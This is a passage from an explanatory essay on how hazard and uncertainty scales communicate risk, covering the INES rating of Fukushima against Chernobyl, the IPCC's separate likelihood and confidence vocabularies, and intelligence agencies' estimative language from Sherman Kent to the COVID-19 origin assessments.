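Level 7 begins at 50,000 TBq, about 1 per cent of the Chernobyl release. The borders below it are a factor of ten apart. If the same spacing continued upwards, level 7 would end at 500,000 TBq and level 8 at 5 million. NISA's April estimate would then put Fukushima at level 7, the Nuclear Safety Commission's would put it at level 8, and Chernobyl would just reach level 9.

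The designers stopped at 7 because a release of that size corresponds to a large fraction of the radioactive material in a reactor's core, so a single reactor could not release much more than Chernobyl did. They also saw Chernobyl as the top of the scale, and one of their main concerns was to keep less severe accidents clearly separate from it. They managed this for Three Mile Island. But they set the start of level 7 a hundredfold below Chernobyl's release, with no division in between, and the 2011 Fukushima accident fell within that range.

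Any scale with a fixed number of levels will have this problem if the quantity it measures has no agreed maximum. The problem is worst when the rare extreme events are many times larger than the rest, because those are the events people most want to compare. Adding levels would help, but it would also have given Japan more thresholds to cross as its estimates changed. The revision from 370,000 to 770,000 TBq would have caused another alarming rise, from level 7 to level 8, without any new release. Publishing the estimated release and its range beside the level avoids this. NISA did publish the figures in April, and the second paragraph of its statement put the release at approximately 10 per cent of Chernobyl's.

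### The reaction, and the IAEA's reply

Much of the press coverage explained that the two accidents were different, which suggests that reporters expected the shared number to mislead readers. Foreign Policy Blogs said there was no "high 7" or "low 7". Merrifield thought the rating might be too high and the IAEA might need to revisit its criteria. But Scientific American's *Is Fukushima really as bad as Chernobyl?* took the new level as a sign that the accident was "far worse than anyone cared to admit" in the preceding weeks.

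The difference between two levels can't be converted into a ratio when different criteria set them. Three Mile Island is at level 5 because its fuel melted, whereas Fukushima reached level 7 because of the amount of radioactive material that escaped. The same article called Fukushima roughly 100 times worse than Three Mile Island, as two tenfold steps would imply. But the release at Three Mile Island was orders of magnitude too small even for level 4, so Fukushima's was at least tens of thousands of times as large.

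Flory told reporters that Fukushima was "a totally different accident" (CTV News' *Fukushima is no Chernobyl, IAEA says as level raised*). Chernobyl's reactor was running when it exploded, and a graphite fire then carried material over long distances. He called the rating a communications tool and denied that Japan had played down the accident, saying it had started evacuating people before anyone could measure the total release (VOA's *IAEA* (2011)). He said INES gave the public a broad assessment and did not indicate concrete threat levels.

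This answers the charge that the rating came too late to protect anyone, but it is less convincing as a defence of the scale. Although the manual warns against using INES to compare the safety records of plants or countries, it also describes the scale's purpose as putting events into perspective, and cites earthquake scales as a model. People can hardly put an accident into perspective without comparing it with others. The communication was not prompt either, given that countries are supposed to report serious events within 24 hours if possible, with a provisional rating if necessary.

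### Did they need the same countermeasures?

In both accidents, the basic measures were to move people away, keep contaminated food off the market, and limit the dose to the thyroid. Level 7 passes the same-response test for someone living beside either plant, because the right response in both cases was to leave. According to the manual, sheltering and evacuation are also expected at level 6, so the border between levels 6 and 7 makes little difference to that person.

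The measures had to differ in extent and timing. Smoke from Chernobyl carried contamination across much of Europe, so governments far away had to think about their own food supplies, while the fallout from Fukushima was more local. According to Merrifield, people near Chernobyl stayed for days and kept eating contaminated food, while Japan evacuated the surrounding area early and stopped sales of contaminated milk and spinach. The work inside the plants differed even more. Crews at Chernobyl had to put out a burning reactor, while those at Fukushima had to keep three damaged reactors cool and find somewhere to store the water.

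Within Japan, what people needed to do depended on where they were. On 11 April, the day before the rise to level 7, the government announced that it would evacuate more places beyond 20 km from the plant, where residents might receive over 20 millisieverts in the following year. Measurements that day in eastern Fukushima Prefecture, all more than 30 km from the plant, ranged from 0.2 to 25 microsieverts an hour. Someone who spent a year outdoors at a constant 2.3 microsieverts an hour would receive about 20 millisieverts, so this range included places where people could stay and places they had to leave. In nearly all the other prefectures, the rate was below 0.1 microsieverts an hour, within the normal range. A single national rating of 7 could not help any of these residents decide what to do, and the government did not use it for that.

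### A magnitude scale with no top

The geophysicist David Smythe proposed a replacement for INES in 2011, modelled on earthquake magnitudes. His Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale uses the same iodine-131 equivalent, R, in terabecquerels, and counts only what escapes into the air outside the plant:

M = log₁₀(20 × R).

Each whole-number step is a tenfold increase in the release, and the scale has no upper limit. The factor of 20 puts the INES borders of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 TBq at magnitudes of exactly 4, 5 and 6.

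| Release | R (TBq) | 20 × R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, NISA, April 2011 | 370,000 | 7.4 million | 6.9 |
| Fukushima, Nuclear Safety Commission | 630,000 | 12.6 million | 7.1 |
| Chernobyl | 5.2 million | 104 million | 8.0 |

The difference between the accidents is now visible, and a revised estimate changes the number slightly instead of moving an accident to another level. But the result depends on how accurate the estimate of R, the amount released, is. Smythe's *Nuclear accidents* also gives Chernobyl 8.0 but puts Fukushima at 7.5, which implies that Fukushima released about 1.6 million TBq and that Chernobyl's release was only about three times as large.

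Smythe's figures for other large accidents are more doubtful. He puts Three Mile Island at 7.9, almost as high as Chernobyl, which implies a release of about 4 million TBq. The IAEA inferred from the low doses that the release was far below the tens of terabecquerels needed for level 4. Smythe accuses the American government and courts of suppressing evidence, and cites research by the epidemiologist Steve Wing that found more cancer downwind. Such a finding would be a reason to recheck the official doses, but it isn't enough to establish the size of the release. He also gives Kyshtym 7.3, whereas the IAEA's similar example works out at 5.6, a release about fifty times smaller.

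Smythe argues from these figures that an accident as bad as his top four will happen every 12 to 15 years, and that INES, with two level 7s in 60 years, underestimates the danger by at least a factor of two. That conclusion depends on counting Three Mile Island and Kyshtym among the four. The IAEA's figures for those two would leave only Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the interval would return to about 30 years.

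Smythe is right to distinguish a release from its effects. Seismologists give an earthquake one magnitude for its size and separate intensities for the shaking in each place. The nuclear equivalent would be a magnitude for the accident and a map of dose rates for the people near it. Neither would measure the harm done by an evacuation, and his scale also leaves out radioactive material that reaches the sea, which is an important omission for Fukushima.

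The risk researchers Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette compared INES levels with the costs of nuclear accidents and found the two inconsistent. Fukushima would have needed a level of about 10 or 11 to match its cost. Cost reflects the full damage better than the size of the release does, because it includes abandoned homes and lost power stations as well as contamination. However, the same accident costs more in a rich country than in a poor one.

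### Changes since Fukushima

The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) recommends that countries describe an unfolding accident as "at least" a given level, or give a range. For the first days at Fukushima, it suggests "at least Level 3", since the true level could have been anywhere from 3 to 7, and then "at least Level 5" once it was clear that fuel had melted. These provisional ratings would have made the later rise much less surprising. The guidance also warns that raising a provisional level damages trust, and that countries should not use INES to choose emergency measures, because they rate events in hindsight. Rating events in hindsight is a more modest role than prompt communication, which the IAEA designed the scale for.

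Low levels caused confusion too. In August 2013 a tank at Fukushima leaked 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water, and Japan's new regulator rated the leak at level 3. Ozawa (2013) reported in *Japan should stop 'confusing messages' on Fukushima* that the IAEA asked why Japan had rated this leak but not similar ones. The IAEA suggested explaining such leaks to the public without rating each one, since the clean-up could take 40 years and produce a long series of low ratings. The regulator's chairman complained that foreign reporters thought the leak was serious just because it was at level 3, although the scale's name for level 3 is "serious incident".

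In April 2018 delegates from 51 countries reviewed a draft of a new manual that drew on Fukushima and added a chapter on public communication, according to IAEA (2018). In 2025 the American regulator, the NRC, still cited the manual's 2008 edition, which the IAEA printed in 2009. The scale remains in use, and in January 2026 the NRC reissued its directive on taking part, *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026). In reference material updated in 2024, Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013) still describes Fukushima's level as equivalent to Chernobyl's.

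## Keeping confidence apart from likelihood in climate assessments

Japan's regulator put brackets around its early Fukushima ratings to show that they were incomplete. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has a much more developed system for showing how good its evidence is. It uses one set of words for likelihood and another for confidence, and has spent more than twenty years trying to stop people from confusing the two.

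### The two vocabularies

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out how a team of authors rates its confidence in a finding. The team judges the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings it chooses one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Better evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but the note doesn't assign a level to each pair of ratings, so two teams could choose different levels for the same pair. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports those two ratings and gives no confidence level.

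Likelihood words stand for ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Many of the ranges are nested. An outcome with a 97 per cent probability is likely, very likely and extremely likely, so "likely" by itself means only that the probability is at least 66 per cent.

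Under these rules, a coin toss landing heads is "about as likely as not", with very high confidence. The phrase would not suit a tennis match between two players the assessor knows nothing about, because Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors not to use it to express a lack of knowledge. They also wrote that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

The choice of vocabulary depends on how much the authors know about a quantity:

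| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| Very little, perhaps not even whether it will rise or fall | Evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction, or its size to within a factor of ten | Confidence, if possible |
| A range for it | The likelihood of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| A probability | Likelihood |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, or points along it |

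In the last two cases confidence should be high or very high, and authors don't have to state it. A "likely" without a stated confidence level therefore usually implies high confidence, but only readers who know the rules will realise this.

### When confidence meant odds

The previous rules made the two scales much harder to tell apart. In its guidance for the Fourth Assessment Report, the IPCC (2005) defined "very high confidence" as at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high" as about 8 in 10, "medium" as about 5 in 10, "low" as about 2 in 10 and "very low" as less than 1 in 10. The same guidance included a likelihood scale much like the present one. Confidence was meant to describe whether a model, analysis or statement was correct, and likelihood whether a well-defined outcome would happen, but a statement with an 80 per cent chance of being true could be called "high confidence"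 or "likely". "Medium confidence" was even more misleading, because it sounds like moderately good evidence but meant that the statement was about as likely to be wrong as right.

The IPCC's three working groups also expressed uncertainty differently. The physical scientists mostly used likelihood, the group on climate impacts used both likelihood and confidence, and the group on cutting emissions used only evidence and agreement.

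The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010. The IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017) lists the review's six recommendations on uncertainty:

1. All three working groups should rate evidence and agreement, and add probabilities where appropriate.
2. Authors should explain how they reached each rating.
3. They should give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and state the basis.
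4. They should not use the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes.
5. The likelihood scale should use numbers as well as words.
6. Where practical, authors should use formal methods to obtain probabilities from experts.

The fourth recommendation dealt with statements such as "high confidence that warming will cause serious problems for coastal towns". Under the 2005 definition this meant an 8 in 10 chance, but it was unclear what would count as a serious problem. The IPCC responded by removing the odds from the confidence scale. Its response to the fifth recommendation was weaker. It promised to display the definitions of the likelihood words more often and encouraged authors to give more precise figures where they could, but it didn't require a number beside each word.

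### How a finding becomes "likely"

In 2013 the IPCC reported that greenhouse gases had "likely" warmed the Earth's surface by an average of 0.5 to 1.3°C between 1951 and 2010. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) describes the steps behind that sentence.

1. Two research teams used climate models to simulate the effects of greenhouse gases and other causes of temperature change. Each team then estimated how strong each effect must have been to produce the observed temperatures, and gave a 90 per cent range.
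2. The IPCC's authors took the smallest range, to one decimal place, that covered both teams' results.
3. A 90 per cent range would normally count as "very likely". The authors lowered this to "likely" because the studies could not account for every source of uncertainty. For example, the simulated effects were themselves uncertain, and the two teams had allowed for this in different ways.
4. The authors gave no confidence level, which implies that it was high or very high.

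The Sixth Assessment Report has enough figures to check the second step. Three studies estimated how much warming humans had caused by 2010–2019:

| Source | Range |
|---|---|
| Ribes and colleagues | 0.89–1.17°C |
| Gillett and colleagues | 0.92–1.30°C |
| Haustein and colleagues | 0.94–1.22°C |
| IPCC, "likely" range | 0.8–1.3°C |

The lowest figure is 0.89, which the IPCC rounded down to 0.8, and the highest is 1.30. The three studies gave 90 per cent ranges, and the IPCC again called the combined range "likely".

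Other findings come with a stated level of confidence. Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2013 the IPCC called it likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence), extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence). Researchers can estimate it from ancient climates, recent warming, the aftermath of volcanic eruptions and climate models. Mastrandrea and colleagues call evidence robust when several independent kinds of good evidence point the same way, and robust evidence with high agreement leads to high confidence. The IPCC presumably judged the evidence about values above 6°C to be weaker.

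The range of 1.5 to 4.5°C also shows why a separate confidence rating is useful. The IPCC had given the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. A reader who saw only the range would not know that the evidence behind it had grown for more than two decades.

### What "likely, medium confidence" means

When a finding has both a likelihood and a confidence label, it isn't clear how the confidence label should affect the likelihood. Some IPCC authors treat the two scales as interchangeable, which makes "likely, medium confidence" two competing ratings of the same thing. Others see confidence as a judgement about the quality of the study that produced the likelihood. That makes more sense, but users still don't know what to do with a probability that the authors only partly trust.

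The findings on climate sensitivity show the difficulty. The IPCC had medium confidence that the chance of a value above 6°C was at most 10 per cent, and high confidence that the chance of a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C was at least 66 per cent. The second finding leaves at most 34 per cent for everything outside that range, including values above 6°C. A value above 6°C therefore seems to have both medium and high confidence.

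In 2018, Helgeson, Bradley and Hill proposed a solution in which confidence applies to the range of probabilities instead of the outcome, and is higher for a wider range. Similarly, someone waiting for a plumber may be fairly sure he will come between two and three o'clock, and very sure he will come this afternoon. The IPCC can therefore have medium confidence that the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C is at most 10 per cent, and high confidence that it is at most 34 per cent.

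Suppose a town wants to know the chance that its harbour will flood this winter. Its tide records and its best computer model both point to less than 10 per cent, but an older model allows for anything up to 33 per cent. The town's scientists could report both of these:

| Probability of a flood | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | Medium |
| 0–33% | High |

The town can rent a barrier for $20,000 that would prevent $100,000 of damage. By the cost-loss rule, it should do so if the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent. The medium-confidence range is entirely below 20 per cent, so the town should not rent the barrier if officials accept medium confidence. If they insist on high confidence, the evidence doesn't settle the question, because the wider range includes chances above and below 20 per cent. If the barrier cost $40,000, the threshold would be 40 per cent. Both ranges are below that,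 so the town should not rent the barrier at either level of confidence.

The proposal also makes it possible to test for contradictions. Each confidence level has its own set of probability distributions, and the set for a higher level must contain the set for a lower one, so the medium-confidence range must lie within the high-confidence range. If the scientists had reported 0–33 per cent with high confidence and 40–60 per cent with medium confidence, at least one statement would have to change.

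This proposal gives the clearest meaning to a pair of labels, but it would change how authors work. They are now supposed to judge the evidence for a finding first and then, if it is good enough, give a likelihood. Under the proposal, they would have to judge the evidence for each probability range and decide which range to publish.

Dethier raises a more basic question about what "66 per cent" means. In classical statistics, 90 per cent means that, in the long run, 90 per cent of ranges calculated this way would contain the true value. In Bayesian statistics, it is the probability that the true value lies in this particular range, given the evidence and some starting assumptions. In the table of warming estimates, the range from Gillett and colleagues is classical and the one from Ribes and colleagues is Bayesian. The IPCC merged them, so neither definition fits the result.

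Dethier concludes that "likely" expresses only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the best method available. This reading fits what the IPCC does and lets authors summarise studies that used very different methods. But such a score isn't automatically a probability that can go into a cost-loss calculation. The harbour example assumes that the town's figures are real probabilities, and users of IPCC findings would have to check in each case whether theirs are too.

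Dethier also suggests that authors should lower the likelihood if they are fairly sure that something the studies left out would weaken the finding, and lower the confidence if they don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken it. "Likely, medium confidence" would then mean that the best method gave a probability of at least 66 per cent but left out something whose effect is unknown. This is a useful rule for anyone writing a new scale, though Dethier acknowledges that IPCC chapters don't apply it consistently.

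### How authors use the words

Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms in three special reports that the IPCC published in 2018 and 2019, and interviewed 12 of their authors and two members of the IPCC's leadership. The summaries for policymakers, which governments approve line by line, averaged 4.3 uncertainty terms a page in the Fourth Assessment and about 11 in the two reports from 2019. Confidence levels made up 79 per cent of the terms in the 2018 summary, and 94 and 98 per cent in the two from 2019.

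Most of the authors Janzwood interviewed saw likelihood as the output of a study and confidence as a judgement about it, but one thought that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust. They also disagreed about whether a likelihood stated without a confidence level implied high confidence. One team had replaced likelihood words with "medium confidence" for its glacier projections because the models were fairly simple, but had not done so consistently. Only two interviewees had worked on a physical-science report, where likelihood words are most common, so the interviews may not represent the authors who use these words most.

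Janzwood also found that low-confidence findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Authors had little space and expected governments to ask why they were reporting things they didn't know. Omitting these findings is understandable, but it can hide a severe outcome just because the evidence about it is poor. Mastrandrea and colleagues had reserved low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, which should include such outcomes. Lab Manager reports that a study of the IPCC's language about sea-level rise from 1990 to 2021 found it confusing and warned that it could lead policymakers to neglect the highest possible rises.

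*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 survey of authors from the Sixth Assessment cycle. Of the 346 people who opened the survey, roughly 150 to 250 answered each main part. The researchers showed respondents "likely" and "very unlikely", each with high or medium confidence, and asked for the lowest and highest probability each combination could mean. Respondents saw each combination once by itself and once in a sentence from an IPCC report.

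| Label | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The scoring was strict, because an answer of 60 to 85 per cent for "likely" would count as wrong even though most of it is inside the official range of 66 to 100 per cent. Even so, the difference between the rows shows that the authors let confidence change the likelihood, which the two scales were supposed to prevent. The official range is the same whatever the confidence, but with medium confidence the authors gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50 per cent.

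Kause and colleagues think this conflicts with the proposal by Helgeson, Bradley and Hill, which pairs wider ranges with higher confidence. The survey measured how authors read the present labels, not how they would read new ones, so it doesn't refute the proposal. But it suggests that the IPCC would have to train authors carefully.

The authors also departed from the guidance when they rated confidence. The guidance calls for no confidence level when evidence and agreement are both low, but only 12 per cent declined to give one.

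### How readers interpret them

Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public in several countries to translate the IPCC's likelihood words into numbers. According to Kause and colleagues' summary of this research, people's answers tend to be too close to the middle of the scale. The answers vary more when the words appear in a sentence from a report than when they stand alone, apparently because people's beliefs about the climate affect how they read the sentence. Putting the range next to the word, as in "likely (66–100%)", brings the answers closer together. This supports the InterAcademy Council's request for numbers, and suggests that the IPCC should have done more than show its definitions more often.

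Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that readers may interpret a word such as "unlikely" differently depending on how severe they think the consequences would be. The same word might then suggest one probability for a deadly flood and another for light rain. Stating the probability as a number reduces this problem.

### The Sixth and Seventh Assessments

The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its Sixth Assessment, mainly for consistency with the Fifth. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC edited by De Pryck and Hulme, describes how government delegates used the guidance's vocabulary when they met online in July and August 2021 to approve the physical-science summary. Saudi Arabia objected to "unequivocally" and argued that "dominant" was not one of the IPCC's calibrated terms. Germany wanted stronger wording and asked why one finding was described as "virtually certain"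 instead of stated as a fact. The chapter treats the repeated Saudi objections as partly a way to slow the meeting down. Precise definitions make it harder for a government to weaken a finding unnoticed, but they also give delegates more words to argue about.

The IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of the Seventh Assessment's physical-science volume between 10 August and 2 October. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), governments have agreed on a budget for 2027 but not on when to publish the three main reports. The IPCC doesn't appear to have announced new guidance on uncertainty, so its authors may well be using the 2010 guidance again. Mach and colleagues, several of whom helped to write that guidance, suggested in 2017 that the IPCC replace the confidence scale with five levels of scientific understanding. *Operationalising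 the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint, recommends an updated framework because confidence levels often depend on expert judgement that others can't retrace.

### A rule for scale designers

A designer can avoid most of these problems by giving likelihood as a number or range, rating the evidence separately, and never changing one to express the other. American intelligence agencies have a similar rule for their estimates. The town's notice might read: "Chance of the harbour flooding this winter: 0–10%. Evidence: medium (tide records and one model; an older model allows up to 33%)." "Evidence" is a better heading than "confidence", which many people will read as odds.

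Weak evidence can still be a good reason for caution. If officials raise an alert level because they have become less sure how great the danger is, as an AI developer might raise a model's risk rating, they should say so. Otherwise the public will assume that the danger has grown.

Stating confidence separately from likelihood makes the text harder to read. Two extra lines are no trouble in a notice about one harbour, but the IPCC's summaries, with 11 uncertainty terms on a page, are difficult for anyone outside the field. A bulletin that covers many hazards could state at the top that the evidence is good unless marked otherwise, and mark only the exceptions. The IPCC already has a default of this kind for its likelihood statements, but explained it in a guidance note for authors, where few readers will look.

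## Keeping confidence apart from likelihood in intelligence estimates

American intelligence analysts began trying to agree on words for likelihood half a century before the IPCC did. The analysts usually have worse evidence than climate scientists, and their readers may have to decide within days whether to send troops.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies finished an estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. They wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior intelligence official who had worked on the estimate, what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

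Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. This disagreement seems to have troubled him even more than the planner's misreading. He told the story in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of odds. They first attached numbers to eleven phrases, but the evidence in most estimates was too poor for such fine distinctions. They tried again with five: "almost certainly not" (about 7 per cent), "probably not" (30), "chances about even" (50), "probable" (75) and "almost certain" (93), each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They kept "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

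Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets" as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself, objected that the table gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, who would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. Kent gave up on an official vocabulary and spent years correcting drafts instead. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, partly supported the poets' point about readers. It found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

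Kent's table had no separate rating for the strength of the evidence. His essay opens with an officer reporting on a new airfield. The officer says it is "almost certainly" military, because of the aircraft parked there, and that the country will "probably" expand it, which is little more than a guess. Readers can tell from these terms that the second statement is less likely, but not that its evidence is far weaker.

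### The American and British rules

The current American rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. The British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

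| American term | Probability | British term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
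| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

Unlike the IPCC's ranges, the British and American ranges don't overlap, except that neighbouring American ranges share endpoints. An event with a 97 per cent chance is therefore "almost certain" and not also "likely". The British ranges have gaps between them, which presumably saves analysts from arguing about whether a chance is 20 or 21 per cent. "Realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 per cent and "likely" starts at about 55, so the British yardstick has no term for an even chance. Kent would also have disliked the word "realistic", although the phrase now has a numerical range.

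The American directive bases confidence in a judgement on the logic behind it, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analysts understand the topic. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For example, they can write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, then say in a new sentence that they have moderate confidence in this judgement and explain why.

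A National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, traces that rule to 2013. Senior officials had complained that they couldn't follow the confidence statements, so Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that confidence and likelihood be stated in separate sentences in the President's Daily Brief and some other reports. The directive extended the rule to all the agencies in 2015, but it still doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence.

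British analysts choose between the same three confidence levels after rating the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. As with other combined ratings, "low" might mean that the sources are poor or that the situation changes every day. Analysts must also write a statement that gives the specific source of the uncertainty and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

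### The Admiralty code

The Admiralty code, an older system for grading individual reports, also uses two ratings. A letter from A to E grades the source's reliability, with F for a source nobody can judge. A number grades the information: 1 for confirmed by other sources, 2 for probably true, 3 for possibly true, 4 for doubtful, 5 for probably false, and 6 for impossible to judge. If a harbour master who has always been accurate reports a submarine in a small lake, the report might be A5. If a known liar says a bridge is closed and two drivers confirm it, the report is E1.

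In practice people tend to merge the two ratings. Studies for the US Army in the 1960s and 1970s found that intelligence staff mostly chose matching pairs, such as B2 or C3, and rarely split ones such as A5. This isn't surprising, since someone with a single report often has little except its source to judge it by. The definitions also link the ratings. According to Kent, a 1 requires confirmation from "other independent or reliable sources", so the number depends partly on the reliability of sources. The number scale isn't properly ordinal either, because 6 comes after "probably false" but means only that the truth is unknown.

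### The search for Bin Laden

In the autumn of 2010 American intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The following March, Obama asked his advisers how likely this was. The head of the CIA's Bin Laden team said 95 per cent. Most said about 80, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60, and a few said 40 or even 30. Obama complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

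The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser analysed the meeting in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014). They argue that the spread of numbers mixed up how likely it was that Bin Laden was there with how unsure the advisers were. Obama needed only one number for the likelihood. Someone who finds 40 and 80 per cent equally believable should act as if the chance is 60, because any other figure would give one of the two more weight. If 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent are equally believable, the same reasoning gives their average, 69 per cent, which is well above Obama's 50.

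Equal weights are only a starting point. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount the lowest estimate because it came from a "Red Team" told to be sceptical, and the team leader may have been too attached to his own case. Averaging also requires everyone to have seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start with a 5 per cent chance of a war. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air-force exercises and raises it to 40. Someone who knew both facts would probably go above 40, so the average of 35 would be too low. Differences in evidence were less of a concern at Abbottabad. Morell said that the advisers were all looking at the same intelligence, and that his own caution came from having worked on the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons.

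A single average would have hidden that last fact. In a later article, *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser report that Obama asked Morell why his figure was so much lower than the team leader's, and that, by Morell's account, the answer helped frame the president's decision. The disagreement was therefore useful to the president, even though conflicting figures were a poor way to state the odds.

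### Two estimates of 60 per cent

Friedman and Zeckhauser also argue that confidence matters most when it shows a decision-maker how far new information could move the estimate. They call this possible shift responsiveness.

Suppose detectives think there is a 60 per cent chance that stolen paintings are in a warehouse. A raid gains $1 million if the paintings are there and loses $1 million if they aren't, because it warns the thieves. A raid now gains 0.6 × $1 million − 0.4 × $1 million = $200,000 on average, and raiding is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 50 per cent.

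The detectives could instead spend $100,000 on a week of surveillance, which would move their estimate to either 20 or 95 per cent. Today's estimate must equal the average of the possible later ones, as with an asteroid's impact probability. If x is the chance of ending at 95 per cent, then

95x + 20(1 − x) = 60, so x = 40/75 = 8/15, or about 53 per cent.

At 95 per cent a raid gains $900,000 on average, and at 20 per cent the detectives don't raid and gain nothing. In a second case, the estimate is also 60 per cent, but no available surveillance would change it.

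| | Average gain from raiding now | Average gain from waiting a week |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate will move to 20% or 95% | $200,000 | 8/15 × $900,000 − $100,000 = $380,000 |
| Nothing available will move it | $200,000 | $200,000 − $100,000 = $100,000 |

The detectives should wait in the first case and raid immediately in the second. A label of "low confidence" would not help them choose, because the evidence may be equally thin in both cases.

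Waiting is only useful if the new estimate might change the decision. Friedman and Zeckhauser invent three versions of the Abbottabad estimate, all starting at 70 per cent. With the detectives' stakes, a raid at 70 per cent gains $400,000, and waiting would add these amounts before the cost of surveillance:

| What analysts may believe in a month | Extra gain from waiting |
|---|---|
| 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | $0 |
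| 0% (5% chance), 50% (20% chance) or 80% (75% chance) | $50,000 |
| 0% (15% chance), 70% (50% chance) or 100% (35% chance) | $150,000 |

In the first version, the estimate changes but never falls below 50 per cent, so the detectives would raid regardless of what they learned. Only the third version justifies spending $100,000.

Obama's choice followed this pattern. In the autumn of 2010 he asked for other ways to collect information about the compound. By spring the agencies had tried the feasible ones without identifying the people inside, and each further week increased the risk that those people would notice the surveillance or leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser think this change was decisive, since little else about the uncertainty had changed. The raid in May 2011 found Bin Laden, but they rightly add that a good outcome doesn't prove the discussion behind it was sound.

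### The origin of COVID-19

In ODNI's 2021 *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins*, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged "with low confidence" that the first infection most likely came from an animal. One agency judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident, and analysts at three others could not settle on either explanation. By 2023 the Energy Department, previously undecided, favored a laboratory origin with low confidence. ProPublica identified the agency with moderate confidence as the FBI.

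The CIA joined them in January 2025. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* (2025) quotes a CIA spokesperson saying the agency "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin is "more likely than a natural origin".

The 2021 summary and the CIA statement both give confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. The directive may not cover the CIA statement, which came from a spokesperson, but the summary broke ODNI's own rule against combining the two.

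Some readers took "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". When the Energy Department's judgement became public, a member of an email discussion list insisted that it meant "NO. it did not" (quoted in *I take it you have had absolutely no training in statistical analysis?* (2023)). Others ignored the confidence level. Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, criticised the Daily Mail for announcing in a headline that the CIA now said the virus "DID" come from a Chinese laboratory. Nobody seems to have measured how common either misreading was.

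News reports made it easier to mistake low confidence for low likelihood. CNN (2023) wrote that the Energy Department had "low confidence" the virus had escaped from a laboratory, which in ordinary English means that the department doubted it. Even a Vice article that carefully explains the difference between likelihood and confidence begins by saying that the department had "low confidence" in the theory.

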